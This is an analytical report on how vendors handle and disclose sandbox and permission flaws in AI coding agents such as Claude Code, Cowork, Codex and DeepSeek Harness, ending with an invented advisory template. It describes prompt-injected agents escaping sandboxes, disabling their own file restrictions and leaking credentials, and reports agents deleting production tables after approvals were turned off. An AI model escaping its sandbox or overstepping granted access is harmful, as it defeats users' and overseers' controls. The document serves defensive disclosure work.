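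In July 2026, Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw called SharedRoot in Cowork for the Mac. According to The Hacker News, Cowork gave its virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's whole disk and relied on access rights inside the virtual machine to hide everything except the folders the user had connected. The agent could use a known Linux kernel flaw to gain administrator rights in the virtual machine, and then read and change any file on the Mac that the logged-in user could. In the demonstration, the researchers connected one folder, sent a short message and saw no permission prompt.

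Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a category for reports that a vendor notes but does not intend to act on, and issued no fix. The latest version of Cowork runs sessions in the cloud by default, which removes the problem, but people who choose to run the agent locally remain exposed. The Hacker News gives no reason for Anthropic's decision and does not connect the new default to the report.

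SharedRoot looks like a vulnerability by the four questions. The attack starts inside the virtual machine, where a vendor has to expect hostile instructions, and ends far outside the single folder the user connected. Sharing the entire disk turned a failure inside the virtual machine into access to the Mac. Anthropic could object that the kernel flaw belongs to Linux and has its own CVE, but that would not account for the decision to share the disk. Accomplish recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the rest read-only. Its researchers argue that new kernel flaws of this kind appear so regularly that Cowork would always be behind if it relied on patching each one.

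Accomplish estimates that the flaw affected about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on a Mac, but the article does not give the basis for that number. The article also describes the flaw in one place as "patched", which conflicts with its account of Anthropic's response. A local user who read only that sentence would have no reason to change anything.

Anthropic had a better case against the report from Armadin, another security company. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Armadin ran commands with full rights inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and removed the network restrictions. Anthropic rejected the report after four days because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. Such an attacker is already outside the sandbox and can usually read the user's files without Cowork's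 help. Controlling the sandbox could still be useful to them, for instance to interfere with Cowork's sessions, but the sandbox is mainly meant to protect the computer from the agent.

### The trusted-folder argument

Anthropic's reply on GhostApproval is one example of the broader argument that no fix can protect a user who trusts hostile code. Developers normally build a project and run its tests soon after they open it. If the project is malicious, its build script can steal their passwords without any agent. A vendor that accepted responsibility for everything a hostile project might do would face endless reports, each with a new way to disguise a harmful file as an innocent one. On this view, it is better to ask users once, clearly, whether they trust the folder, and to treat the answer as final.

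This reasoning is sound where the attacker gains nothing from the agent beyond what an ordinary build would give them. It is weaker when the user has turned on a sandbox, because the build script then runs inside the sandbox too. A sandbox is meant to contain code that might be hostile, and users who trusted everything in the folder would have little need for one. Anthropic itself counts careless users among the risks to agents, such as someone running a destructive command they don't understand.

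A single question at the start also cannot cover everything the agent later reads. Cohen and colleagues point out that agents routinely process bug reports, documentation, logs and web pages, much of it written by strangers. Some of this text arrives after the user has decided to trust the folder. A developer may have good reason to trust a colleague's repository but none to trust a comment that someone posts on it the next day.

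Vendors have not applied the argument consistently. In 2025, Anthropic accepted that a misleading request for consent can be a vulnerability by publishing an advisory about Claude Code's start-up question, which did not make clear what "yes" allowed. It also published one for a flaw in Claude Code's list of safe commands, which let an agent act without asking after the user had trusted the folder. Cursor has gone further. The CVE description of its hook flaw, as Rapid7 reproduces it, lists a malicious workspace as a possible attacker. A related flaw in Cursor's command approvals, from January 2026, let text that the agent read quietly change the conditions under which an approved command ran. Docker, which sells sandboxing products, describes how a developer could approve an ordinary Git command and run an attacker's code instead. That flaw also received a CVE, even though the developer had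 approved the command.

Anthropic's own finding that users accept nearly all permission prompts complicates both sides of the dispute. Many users would probably have approved the GhostApproval edit even if the prompt had named the real file, so a more accurate prompt would have helped only the minority who read it. But the high acceptance rate also makes approval poor evidence that a user understood the risk, and Anthropic relied on approval when it rejected the report.

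The trusted-folder argument therefore justifies limiting what a vendor promises, but it does not excuse a prompt that misstates what the user is agreeing to. Naming the real file in the prompt is a small change, and Anthropic also made it, whichever of the two dates is right. The change does not protect someone who runs a hostile project without a sandbox, but a vendor can make it without claiming that it does.

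### Risky configurations that are not product flaws

A combination of components can be dangerous even when each one works as documented. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) propose recording such cases separately, as agentic posture vulnerabilities. "Posture" means the whole arrangement around an agent: its tools, credentials, network access, approval settings and logs.

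Their main example comes from a team of three developers who had turned off approval for individual commands because the prompts slowed them down. Their machines held credentials for production databases, and during normal debugging, two agents deleted tables there. The tables were temporary copies the developers had made, so no data was lost and the company did not treat the events as security incidents. But nothing in the setup would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table. No vendor could have fixed this with an update, since no product had malfunctioned.

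Under the proposal, an arrangement qualifies if it meets four conditions. It must last beyond a single session and apply to work that people routinely give the agent. The agent must be able to cause a serious effect, and that effect must exceed what anyone authorised, lack a check it should have had, or leave too little evidence to establish what happened.

The record lists the agents and systems involved, the period of exposure, what the agent was authorised to do, what it could do in practice, and who is responsible for fixing the problem. It stays open until someone reduces the agent's access, adds a control or formally accepts the risk. The database team would close it by making production access read-only by default, requiring separate authorisation for changes, and retesting every affected machine. An alert about one deletion command would not be enough, because the agent could cause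 the same kind of damage with a different command in its next task.

The Docker finding shows both the proposal's usefulness and its risk. OpenAI attributed the exposure to a combination of Codex, network access and Docker Desktop, which is close to what Salomon and colleagues describe, while Cursor treated it as a product flaw that needed a patch. A vendor could use the new label to blame customers for a defect in its product. Salomon and colleagues rule this out in principle, since they state that product flaws should still receive CVEs and patches, but they concede that the line between their new category and an ordinary weakness in a company's controls depends partly on judgment.

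The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, and they cannot release the records behind their example. They present the paper as a position to test and make no claim about how common such arrangements are. One of their hypotheses is that teams using the new record would assign owners to more problems and close them faster than teams that only respond to alerts, but nobody has yet reported a test of it.

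Even if it works, the record would belong to the company that runs the agent. That company's security team could use it to track a known risk, but other customers with the same settings would never see it and would still need the vendor to tell them that the combination is dangerous.

### What to publish when declining a report

When a vendor declines a report, it usually publishes no advisory, and the public learns its reasons from the researcher who disagrees with them. Wiz's post gives Anthropic's reasoning on GhostApproval, and Lisichkin's gives OpenAI's reasoning on the Docker finding. Both posts seem to represent the vendors fairly, but users should not have to rely on researchers for a fair account of a vendor's reasons.

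A short public notice would solve much of the problem. It should state the boundary that the vendor defends, the reason the report falls outside it, and the risk that remains for users. For GhostApproval, Anthropic could have written something like this:

| Part of the notice | What it could have said about Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Claude Code asks before it edits a file, but does not undertake to protect users who approve an edit in a trusted folder that contains a malicious link |
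| Reason | The attack requires the user to trust the folder and then approve the edit |
| Remaining risk | In the affected versions, the prompt may name a project file while the edit changes a file elsewhere on the computer |

The last row needs the most care. It should give the affected versions and settings, and anything users can do to avoid the behaviour. If the vendor later changes the behaviour, for whatever reason, the row should also give the version and date of the change. For Claude Code, that would have settled whether the warning arrived in 2.1.32 or later. For Cowork, it would have shown people who run the agent locally that the move to the cloud did not protect them.

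Stating the boundary also lets researchers challenge the decision. A researcher who disagrees with the vendor can compare the notice with the documentation and take both to the body that supervises the vendor's CVE assignments. Buyers can also see when products with similar sandboxes come with different promises, as Cursor and Codex did for Docker.

Such a notice does not need reproduction steps, and a vendor that declines a report because the behaviour is harmless or already documented loses little by describing it. Vendors may still object that the notice would alert attackers to an unfixed weakness. A vendor that believes a plain description would endanger users should review the report again, because that belief is hard to reconcile with its reason for declining.

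## Writing the advisory: product, versions and patch status

Once a vendor accepts a report, it has to explain the flaw to people who will never see that report. The advisory should point them to the fix and help them work out whether an attacker has already used the flaw against them.

### The fields and what readers do with them

Most of the fields below apply to any software. Settings, the attacker's starting position and the boundary matter more for coding agents, because protection varies so much between installations.

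| Field | What it should contain | What a reader does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and bundled component | The exact program or package, and any flawed library inside it | Finds every copy, including those inside other programs |
| Affected range | The first and last vulnerable version in each release line | Compares it with the installed version |
| Operating system | The systems on which the flaw works | Decides which machines to update first |
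| Required settings | What must be on or off, and the default | Checks the configuration of each machine |
| Attacker's starting position | What the attacker must already control | Judges how likely an attack is in their own work |
| Boundary crossed | The protection that failed | Works out which protections still hold |
| Impact | What an attacker could read, change or run | Identifies the data and keys at risk |
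| Severity | A score and the choices behind it | Ranks this update against others |
| Patch status | Fixed, partly fixed, unfixed or will not be fixed, with version and date | Updates, waits or changes product |
| Workaround | A setting that blocks the attack | Protects machines that cannot update yet |
| Past exposure | The traces an attack would leave | Searches for them and replaces keys if necessary |
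| Evidence of exploitation | Where the vendor looked, over what period, and what it found | Decides whether to investigate a possible breach |
| Dates | When the vendor received the report, released the fix and published the advisory | Calculates the exposure window |
| Credit | Who found the flaw | Looks up the finder's own account |

The product field is easy to get wrong because one name often covers several programs. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) reports two fixed versions for one flaw, 2.21.0 for a desktop program and 1.39.3 for a package on npm, a JavaScript software registry. A security team that applied the desktop number to the npm package would treat a fixed copy as vulnerable.

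A single affected range can also hide differences in risk between versions. The Hacker News' *New wp2shell WordPress Core Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code* (2026) covers two flaws in WordPress, the website software, that an attacker had to combine to run code on a site. Versions 6.9 and 7.0 had both flaws, but version 6.8 had only one. The article gives a separate affected range and fixed version for each release line, so the owner of a 6.8 site can see that attackers can't use these flaws to run code on it.

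A flaw may affect users on only some operating systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026), a flaw in the coding agent OpenCode affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, but only on Windows and its Linux subsystem. A team that uses only Macs could install the update on its normal schedule.

A notice from Cline, an open-source coding assistant, is a good example of how to tell users about past exposure. In February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing token to release a version that installed another program, OpenClaw, without permission. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that Cline named the one bad version, 2.3.0, and the roughly eight-hour period when people could install it. Its extensions for two code editors were unaffected. Users could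 check their installation date, look for OpenClaw and remove it. Ordinary flaws rarely leave such an obvious trace, but the vendor usually knows better than its users what to look for.

### The public record of CVE-2026-25725

In Claude Code versions before 2.1.2, the sandbox failed to protect a settings file that did not exist when the agent started, so code inside the sandbox could plant commands that ran outside it after a restart. The CVE record is MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026). GitHub's advisory, which OSV reproduces under the same title, has a few more details.

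| Field | What the CVE record supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Product and component | Claude Code and the sandbox program bubblewrap | The name of the npm package, which is in the GitHub advisory |
| Affected range | Every version before 2.1.2 | The first version with the flaw |
| Operating system | Nothing explicit | A statement that bubblewrap is a Linux program |
| Required settings | The settings file was missing at startup | A reminder that the sandbox is off by default |
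| Starting position | Malicious code already running in the sandbox | How that code might get there |
| Boundary crossed | The write protection on a configuration file | Nothing important |
| Impact | Commands run with the host's privileges after a restart | Examples of the files and keys at risk |
| Severity | 7.7, high | An explanation of the choices behind the score |
| Patch status | Patched in 2.1.2 | The release date of 2.1.2 |
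| Workaround | Nothing | A way to protect older versions |
| Past exposure | Nothing | How to recognise a planted settings file |
| Evidence of exploitation | "None", from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | A statement from Anthropic |
| Dates | Identifier reserved on 5 February 2026, record published on 6 February | The dates of the report and the fix |
| Credit | Discovery marked "unknown" | The reporter, whom the GitHub advisory thanks by username |

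The record is good enough for a developer who only wants to know whether to update, but much less useful to someone who ran an older version on an untrusted project. The planted commands would have stayed in the project's settings after the attack, and the record leaves out whether version 2.1.2 removes or ignores them. A sentence advising users to check their settings for hooks they had not added would have covered this.

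A workaround would also have helped readers. Since the flaw applied only when the settings file was missing, creating an ordinary one before starting the agent would probably have blocked the attack. Anthropic's engineers could have confirmed this, but users who relied on the record had to guess whether it would work.

CISA made its assessment about 71 minutes after the record appeared, so it shows that the agency knew of no exploitation at that moment but is little evidence about the months that followed. NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, has no independent severity score, only the one GitHub supplied as the CNA.

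The affected range changes as databases copy it. The GitHub advisory lists all npm versions before the fix as vulnerable. A second OSV entry, generated from the CVE record, covers the public code repository instead. Its range includes all code before the fix, but its list of affected versions contains only 2.0.73, 2.0.74, 2.0.76, 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. A scanner that matches only the listed versions would miss older 2.0 releases that fall within the range. The range itself may be too broad, because nobody has published when the flaw first appeared.

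A later advisory for Claude Code fills two of these gaps. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) identifies the macOS sandbox as the one that failed and states that a reliable attack required the user to clone a malicious repository containing a prompt injection.

### Docker Sandboxes and leaked credentials

CVE-2026-136998 affects Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines. PCQuest lists the affected versions as "from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0" and reports that Docker released the fix on 30 November 2026. Version 0.55.0 contains the fix, so "until" must mean "before". Listing the first affected version lets anyone on an older version rule out this flaw, which the Claude Code record does not allow.

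The flaw was in Docker's proxy, which keeps passwords and access keys outside the virtual machine and handles logins for the agent. The proxy did not properly enforce the approved destinations for those keys, so a change to a third-party agent kit could send them elsewhere without a new approval. The virtual machine's isolation stayed intact, so an advisory that called this only "a sandbox escape" might lead a security team to search the laptop for altered files instead of checking the accounts that the keys unlock.

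PCQuest lists 13 affected services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. The list helps users judge the damage, since a stolen AI key may run up a large bill while a stolen GitHub token may expose private source code. PCQuest advises users to update, replace any keys that may have leaked, and check their bills and repository activity. The extra steps matter because updating to version 0.55.0 cannot recover a key that an attacker already has.

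PCQuest's statement that the findings "do not confirm widespread exploitation" is less helpful, because it could mean that there were no attacks, a few attacks, or no investigation. PCQuest credits Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs with the discovery and notes that the demonstration used a test key. An advisory should describe the demonstration separately from any search for real attacks.

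An earlier record for the same product shows that a vendor can identify the failed boundary in a few words. OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) explains that Docker applied its list of permitted hosts to web traffic but not to DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of host names. Readers can tell from this that the flaw is in the network limit, not the limits on files.

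### The DeepSeek Harness flaw and its pre-release fix

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek Harness, an open-source coding agent, in August 2026. Its sandbox restricted file writes, but the agent could still reach the program's control interface, which required no login and could switch the sandbox off. OX Security, which sells security products for AI-written code, found the flaw, and its *CVE-2026-82533* gives a clear timeline. OX reported the flaw on 24 August to VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA. DeepSeek fixed it on 27 August, OX retested the fix on 30 August, and VulnCheck published the record on 8 September.

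The fixed version is harder to identify. OX and VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing* both give it as 0.1.2-alpha.1, an early test release. But The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that the fixed releases on npm start at 0.1.2-alpha.2. npm users therefore need a different version number from the one in the official record.

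The version order is also confusing. The last vulnerable release was 0.1.1-rc.2, a release candidate, which is normally a later stage than an alpha. The 0.1.2 alpha is still newer, because 0.1.2 comes after 0.1.1. OSV took the fixed version from the prose description and lists four release candidates as affected.

For this product, the advisory needed to state whether a normal npm installation contained the fix and, if not, which version to request. "Update to the latest version" would have been poor advice because, according to electrikman.ru's *DeepSeek Harness*, the newest pre-release on GitHub in September differed from the version npm installed by default, and users had to request the alpha line explicitly.

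VulnCheck's description could also lead users to underestimate their risk. It focuses on outsiders who trick the control interface into treating them as local, an attack that worked only if the user had made the interface reachable from another machine. It does not mention that a sandboxed agent could use the same interface on a default installation after reading an attacker's text. A developer who had never opened the interface to a network might reasonably conclude that the flaw did not affect them.

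VulnCheck scored the DeepSeek Harness flaw 9.4, while GitHub scored CVE-2026-25725 7.7. In both cases, code could escape the sandbox and run with the user's access. The scores differ because VulnCheck counted serious harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one, while GitHub counted none, and because GitHub assumed that the attack works only under certain conditions. The remote attack and the default settings support a higher score for DeepSeek Harness, but part of the gap comes from how the two organisations define "the vulnerable system".

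### Patch status after Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, Air Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four coding agents. Plugin marketplaces can pin a plugin to one reviewed snapshot of its code. The agents requested that snapshot but never checked what they received, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so an attack could reach an installed plugin without the user doing anything. Air Security sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and claims that both protected its customers.

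Headlines about "patched" and "unpatched" agents conceal four different situations.

| Product | Patch status | What its users could do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Update |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | Update |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix at publication | Restrict where plugins come from |
| Gemini CLI | Deprecated, will not be fixed | Move to another agent or stop using plugins |

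Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), a post on a small technology blog, has the most recent review of these entries. It found no Copilot changelog entry for a fix as of 27 September, and no CVE or vendor advisory for the flaw as of its publication on 6 October. The changelog for Codex 0.146.0 names the new check. The notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 do not mention it, so users have only Air Security's account, including its report that Anthropic confirmed the fix.

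An advisory that says "no fix" should also explain who remains at risk. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's position that its platform blocks the misleading names the attack relies on. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. If both are right, Copilot users could reduce the risk by accepting plugins only from GitHub, and Microsoft could have told them so in an advisory. The fix appears to be small, as *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a one-line check that the downloaded code matches the pin.

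An installed copy of Gemini CLI still runs and still has the flaw after the product is deprecated, so the advisory should list the status as "will not be fixed" instead of "deprecated" and give the date support ends. Google advises users to move to Antigravity, which, according to Help Net Security, has no plugin pinning of the kind that failed. Users who move avoid this flaw but lose the protection that pinning was supposed to provide. Google has also accepted two of Pillar's reports about Antigravity as valid without announcing patches, so an advisory that recommends a replacement should mention any open flaws in it.

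After an update, an agent may check new downloads correctly but still run a plugin that an attacker replaced before the update. In addition to listing the flaw as "fixed", the advisory should state whether the update rechecks installed plugins or users have to reinstall them.

### Versions under automatic updates

The GitHub advisory for CVE-2026-25725 gives no date for the automatic update that delivered the fix. Even after an update, an agent may keep running its old version until the user restarts it. A vendor should therefore state when the update was released, when it reached all eligible users, and whether a restart is necessary.

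The advisory should also list the installations that automatic updates do not reach. When WordPress pushed forced updates for its two flaws, it did not say whether they would reach sites whose owners had turned automatic updates off. The Hacker News advised owners to check which version they were running. Developers who have disabled updates for a coding agent also need to know whether a forced update will reach them.

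Fixes for older release lines help teams that pin versions. WordPress patched three release lines, so the owner of a 6.8 site could install 6.8.6 without moving to 7.0. The Claude Code advisory recommends the latest version to users who update manually, although its data lists 2.1.2 as the first fixed version.

Upgrading only to the first fixed version can leave users exposed to other flaws. A team that pinned its build server to Claude Code 2.1.2 would have fixed one flaw but remained exposed to Plugin4Shell, which Anthropic fixed in 2.1.179. Vendors could list both the first release that fixes the flaw and the oldest release with no known unfixed flaws.

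### Flaws in shared libraries

A library is code that many programs reuse, often by including their own copy. Its maintainer can fix the original but cannot update those copies. Hacktron's *Security Advisories* handles this well in its entry for libheif, an image library. The entry lists versions 1.22.0 to 1.23.1 as affected and 1.23.2 as fixed, and adds that applications with a bundled copy must update that copy too.

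When a flaw is in a library, each product that includes the library needs its own advisory, because the product's users may not know the library is there. This problem arose with CVE-2025-66479, a flaw in a sandbox library used by Claude Code. Pillar's researchers traced a flaw in OpenCode to a dependency that passed web addresses unsafely to the Windows command shell. OpenCode added a check to its own code, but the researchers considered updating the dependency the crucial part of the fix. Users need to know which OpenCode release includes the repaired dependency, because the dependency's version number alone means little to them.

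Version numbers can also make a safe machine look vulnerable. After a serious flaw in the compression library Brotli in October 2026, Hacktron's *October’s Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On* warned that Linux distributions may add the fix to an older release without adopting the new version number. Build servers often run Linux, so their operators should check the distribution's security tracker.

The same flaw can also affect several related products. AISLE found that clicking a malicious link could run code without confirmation in Cursor, VS Code and Antigravity, and reports that all three now have fixes. The three editors have separate version numbers, so users of one cannot learn which version to install from an advisory for another.

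### Deployment dates for hosted agents

For a hosted agent, the vendor has to list the times when the vulnerable code was running instead of a range of affected versions. Customers can compare these times with their records of when they used the agent, which repositories they opened and which keys they gave it.

The affected period starts when the flawed version reached the first server and should end only when the last server or running container has switched to the fixed version, which may be hours or days after the vendor announces a fix. If the vendor updated regions or customer groups at different times, the advisory should list a separate period for each. All times need a time zone so that a customer who ran a task on the final day can tell whether it fell inside the period.

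A vendor that hosts its product can look for past attacks more easily, because it holds the logs. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a case from GitHub, which offers both a hosted service and a version that companies install on their own servers. Wiz reported a flaw that allowed users to run commands on GitHub's servers. GitHub fixed its hosted service within six hours, then searched its logs for an unusual code path that any attack would trigger, and found no exploitation. Customers with the installed version were advised to upgrade and review their logs themselves, because GitHub could do neither for them.

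If a coding agent is offered as both an installed program and a hosted service, the advisory should give version numbers for the program and deployment times for the service. It should also state what the vendor checked in its logs and whether those logs covered the whole period of exposure.

### A completed template

The advisory below describes an invented flaw in Larkspur, an invented coding agent with an installed and a hosted version. It leaves out reproduction steps because users don't need them to act on it.

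| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Larkspur did not restore its file restrictions when a user resumed a session |
| Product and bundled component | Larkspur for the command line, both the npm package and the stand-alone installer, and Larkspur Cloud. The flaw is in Boxwren, the sandbox library they include, versions 0.9.0 to 0.9.4. The Larkspur editor extension does not use Boxwren and is not affected. |
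| Affected range | Larkspur 3.3.0 to 3.3.11 and 3.4.0 to 3.4.6. Versions before 3.3.0 do not contain the flaw. |
| Hosted exposure | Larkspur Cloud was vulnerable from 09:10 UTC on 2 March 2026 to 17:40 UTC on 14 May 2026, when the last container received the fix. |
| Operating system | Linux and the Linux subsystem on Windows. The macOS version uses a different sandbox and is not affected. |
| Required settings | The user had switched on the sandbox, which is off by default, and resumed an earlier session. With the sandbox off, these file restrictions never apply. |
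| Attacker's starting position | The attacker can place text in a repository or web page that the agent reads, and the model follows it. The attacker needs no account on the user's machine. |
| Boundary crossed | The limit on writing outside the workspace failed because of a missing check. The limit on network access still worked. |
| Impact | Commands could change any file that the user could change, including files that run automatically at login. In Larkspur Cloud, they could change files only in the same customer's container. |
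| Severity | CVSS 4.0 score of 7.7, high. The score treats the developer's computer as the vulnerable system and counts no harm to other systems. |
| Patch status | Fixed in 3.3.12 and 3.4.7. Automatic updates install 3.4.7, which takes effect after a restart. Teams that have pinned a 3.3 version can move to 3.3.12. Both releases include Boxwren 0.9.5. |
| Workaround | Start a new session instead of resuming an old one. |
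| Past exposure | Search the session log for resumed sessions, then look for files outside the workspace that changed while they ran. If one of those sessions opened an untrusted repository, check the login files and replace any keys stored on the machine. The update does not undo earlier changes. |
| Evidence of exploitation | Larkspur's security team searched the cloud logs from 9 March to 14 May and found no attacks. Logs for 2 to 8 March no longer exist. The company knows of no attacks on installed copies but does not collect the logs that would reveal them. |
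| Dates | First vulnerable release on 2 March 2026, report received on 28 April, fixed versions released on 12 May, cloud update completed on 14 May, advisory published on 15 May |
| Credit | Jane Example, an independent researcher |

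## Fixes released without an advisory

A vendor can also fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Users who update receive the fix but are not told that their earlier version was vulnerable. Anthropic fixed two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox between November 2025 and spring 2026 and published no advisory for Claude Code about either. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, made both fixes public, and Anthropic has responded to him about the second.

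### Two flaws in the network sandbox

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates the sandbox to version 2.0.24, released on 20 October 2025 for Linux and macOS. The sandbox's network isolation relies on the relay that checks host names against the user's list. Anthropic wrote that this isolation "ensures that Claude can only connect to approved servers", so that a prompt-injected agent could not leak secrets. Both flaws broke this promise by allowing connections that no user had approved.

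The first flaw affected users who wanted to block all network access. According to the documentation, they could do this by leaving the list of approved hosts empty. But the code applied the network limit only if the list had at least one entry, so an empty list let sandboxed commands reach any server on the internet.

The second flaw affected people whose list contained a wildcard, an entry that approves every host under a domain. The relay's filter and the operating system read the same host name differently, so the filter could approve a name that appeared to belong to a permitted domain while the operating system connected to another host. The security company Penligent describes the error as a mismatch between the layer that applied the user's policy and the layer that looked up the address.

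| | Empty-list flaw | Host-name flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that exposed a user | Sandbox on, no approved hosts | Sandbox on, a wildcard among the approved hosts |
| First vulnerable version | 2.0.24, 20 October 2025 | 2.0.24, 20 October 2025 |
| First fixed version | 2.0.55, 26 November 2025 | 2.1.88, 31 March 2026, according to Anthropic, or 2.1.90, 1 April 2026, according to Guan |
| Exposure window | 37 days | 162 or 163 days |
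| CVE | For the sandbox library only | None |

These windows depend on Guan's claim that the first release of the sandbox already had both flaws. Because the windows overlap, a team that began with an empty list and changed to a wildcard before the 26 November fix would have had no reliable network limit at any point until spring. A list of exact host names seems to have avoided both problems. People who never turned the sandbox on had no network limit for the flaws to bypass.

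### The unclear status of version 2.1.89

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic said it added the second fix to the public code of sandbox-runtime, the library behind the sandbox, on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 four days later. Guan counts every version before 2.1.90 as vulnerable.

| Version | Release date | Status according to Anthropic | Status according to Guan |
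|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.87 | 29 March | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 2.1.88 | 31 March | Fixed | Vulnerable |
| 2.1.89 | 1 April | Fixed, by implication | Vulnerable |
| 2.1.90 | 1 April | Fixed | Fixed |

The release notes are inconclusive. NewReleases' copy of the original 2.1.88 notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.88*, lists dozens of changes but none to the network sandbox. The 2.1.89 notes do not mention the network sandbox either. The 2.1.90 notes, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, include stricter permission checks for Windows PowerShell but nothing about host names.

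Version 2.1.88, the first that Anthropic calls fixed, was available only briefly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the package contained a file that revealed Claude Code's full source code. Anthropic then removed the release from npm and GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*, which dates the release to 30 March. Users could therefore no longer install it from the usual places. Anthropic's current changelog omits 2.1.88.

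Many of the entries in the 2.1.88 notes reappear under 2.1.89, so Anthropic seems to have reissued the withdrawn release with some additions. The repaired library was probably carried over too, which favours Anthropic's account. For someone with automatic updates, the disagreement concerns a single day. It matters more for a build server pinned to 2.1.89, which is either safe or has been vulnerable ever since. Anthropic has published nothing about the release that settles the question, and the release date doesn't help because 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 came out on the same day.

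Without an advisory, other organisations had to write their own guidance. *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* (2026), by the threat tracker OffSeq, recommends version 2.1.88 or later and advises users to update "when convenient", in text it labels as suggested by AI. It also claims that users must update manually, although standard installations of Claude Code update themselves. *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, by Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, repeats the 2.1.88 figure. The researcher who reported the flaw considers version 2.1.89 vulnerable, but OffSeq's advice does not mention this.

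### Why CVE-2025-66479 names the library

Anthropic published an advisory for the first flaw, but only for the sandbox-runtime library. GitHub's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025) appeared on 4 December 2025, eight days after the fix reached Claude Code, which it does not mention. It says that sandbox-runtime failed to enforce the network limit if the user had allowed no domains, and lists 0.0.16 as the fixed version. The CVE record, GitHub's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025), followed about four hours later.

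Guan asked for a CVE for Claude Code as well. In *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026), he says Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library." This is a reasonable argument against a second CVE, since each CVE tracks one vulnerability and two numbers for the same error could lead security teams to count it twice. But a CVE record can list several affected products, so Anthropic could have added Claude Code to the existing one, or published an advisory for Claude Code that cited the library's CVE. Guan points out that when React, a library for building websites, had a serious flaw in the same month, the makers of React and of Next.js, which is built on React, each warned their own users.

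The choice of name affected who could find the record. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) files it under the npm package for sandbox-runtime, and Guan doubts that most Claude Code users know this library exists. Until April 2026, Claude Code also shipped as bundled JavaScript, with its source files merged into a single program by a build tool. A scanner that looks for separately installed packages might therefore have missed the library.

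A security team that did find the record would probably have given it low priority. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a CVSS score of 1.8 out of 10. The settings-file flaw in Claude Code's sandbox, CVE-2026-25725, scored 7.7. Guan considers 1.8 too low for people who relied on the documented isolation. He has a point, because the network limit did nothing for anyone with an empty allowlist.

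Sources also differ on who found this flaw. GitHub's advisory thanks a developer with the username bendrucker, and SecurityWeek attributes the discovery to "a different researcher" from Guan, but Lyons credits Guan with finding both flaws. Guan's chronology reconciles these accounts. He writes that bendrucker raised the problem publicly on GitHub on 18 November, and that he himself found it independently and reported it to Anthropic three days later, with a demonstration in Claude Code.

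### The dispute over the second flaw

Guan reported the second flaw on 3 April 2026 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because its own staff had already found and fixed the flaw. A spokesperson told Lyons that the fix was a public commit, a recorded change in a code repository, and that "Anyone can view" it.

Anthropic is right that the commit came a week before the report, and Guan does not dispute this. That is a good reason to refuse him a bounty, but it doesn't affect whether users needed a warning, because their risk was the same whoever found the flaw. The CVE Program recommends disclosure whenever someone other than the vendor needs to act or assess their risk, and that applies to flaws the vendor finds itself.

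A public commit is also a poor way to inform users. To learn about the flaw from the commit, a developer would have had to know that Claude Code relied on sandbox-runtime, follow changes to that library, and recognise this change as a security fix. They would then have had to work out which Claude Code release included it.

The omission was more misleading because Anthropic's changelog explicitly describes fixes for vulnerabilities in versions 2.1.2, 2.1.7 and 2.1.101. Readers of those entries will reasonably assume that a release without one contains no security fix. Guan believes Anthropic's only mention of the fix for the first flaw is an entry in the 2.0.55 notes about how the relay looks up host names. That entry may describe an unrelated change, in which case the notes omitted the fix entirely.

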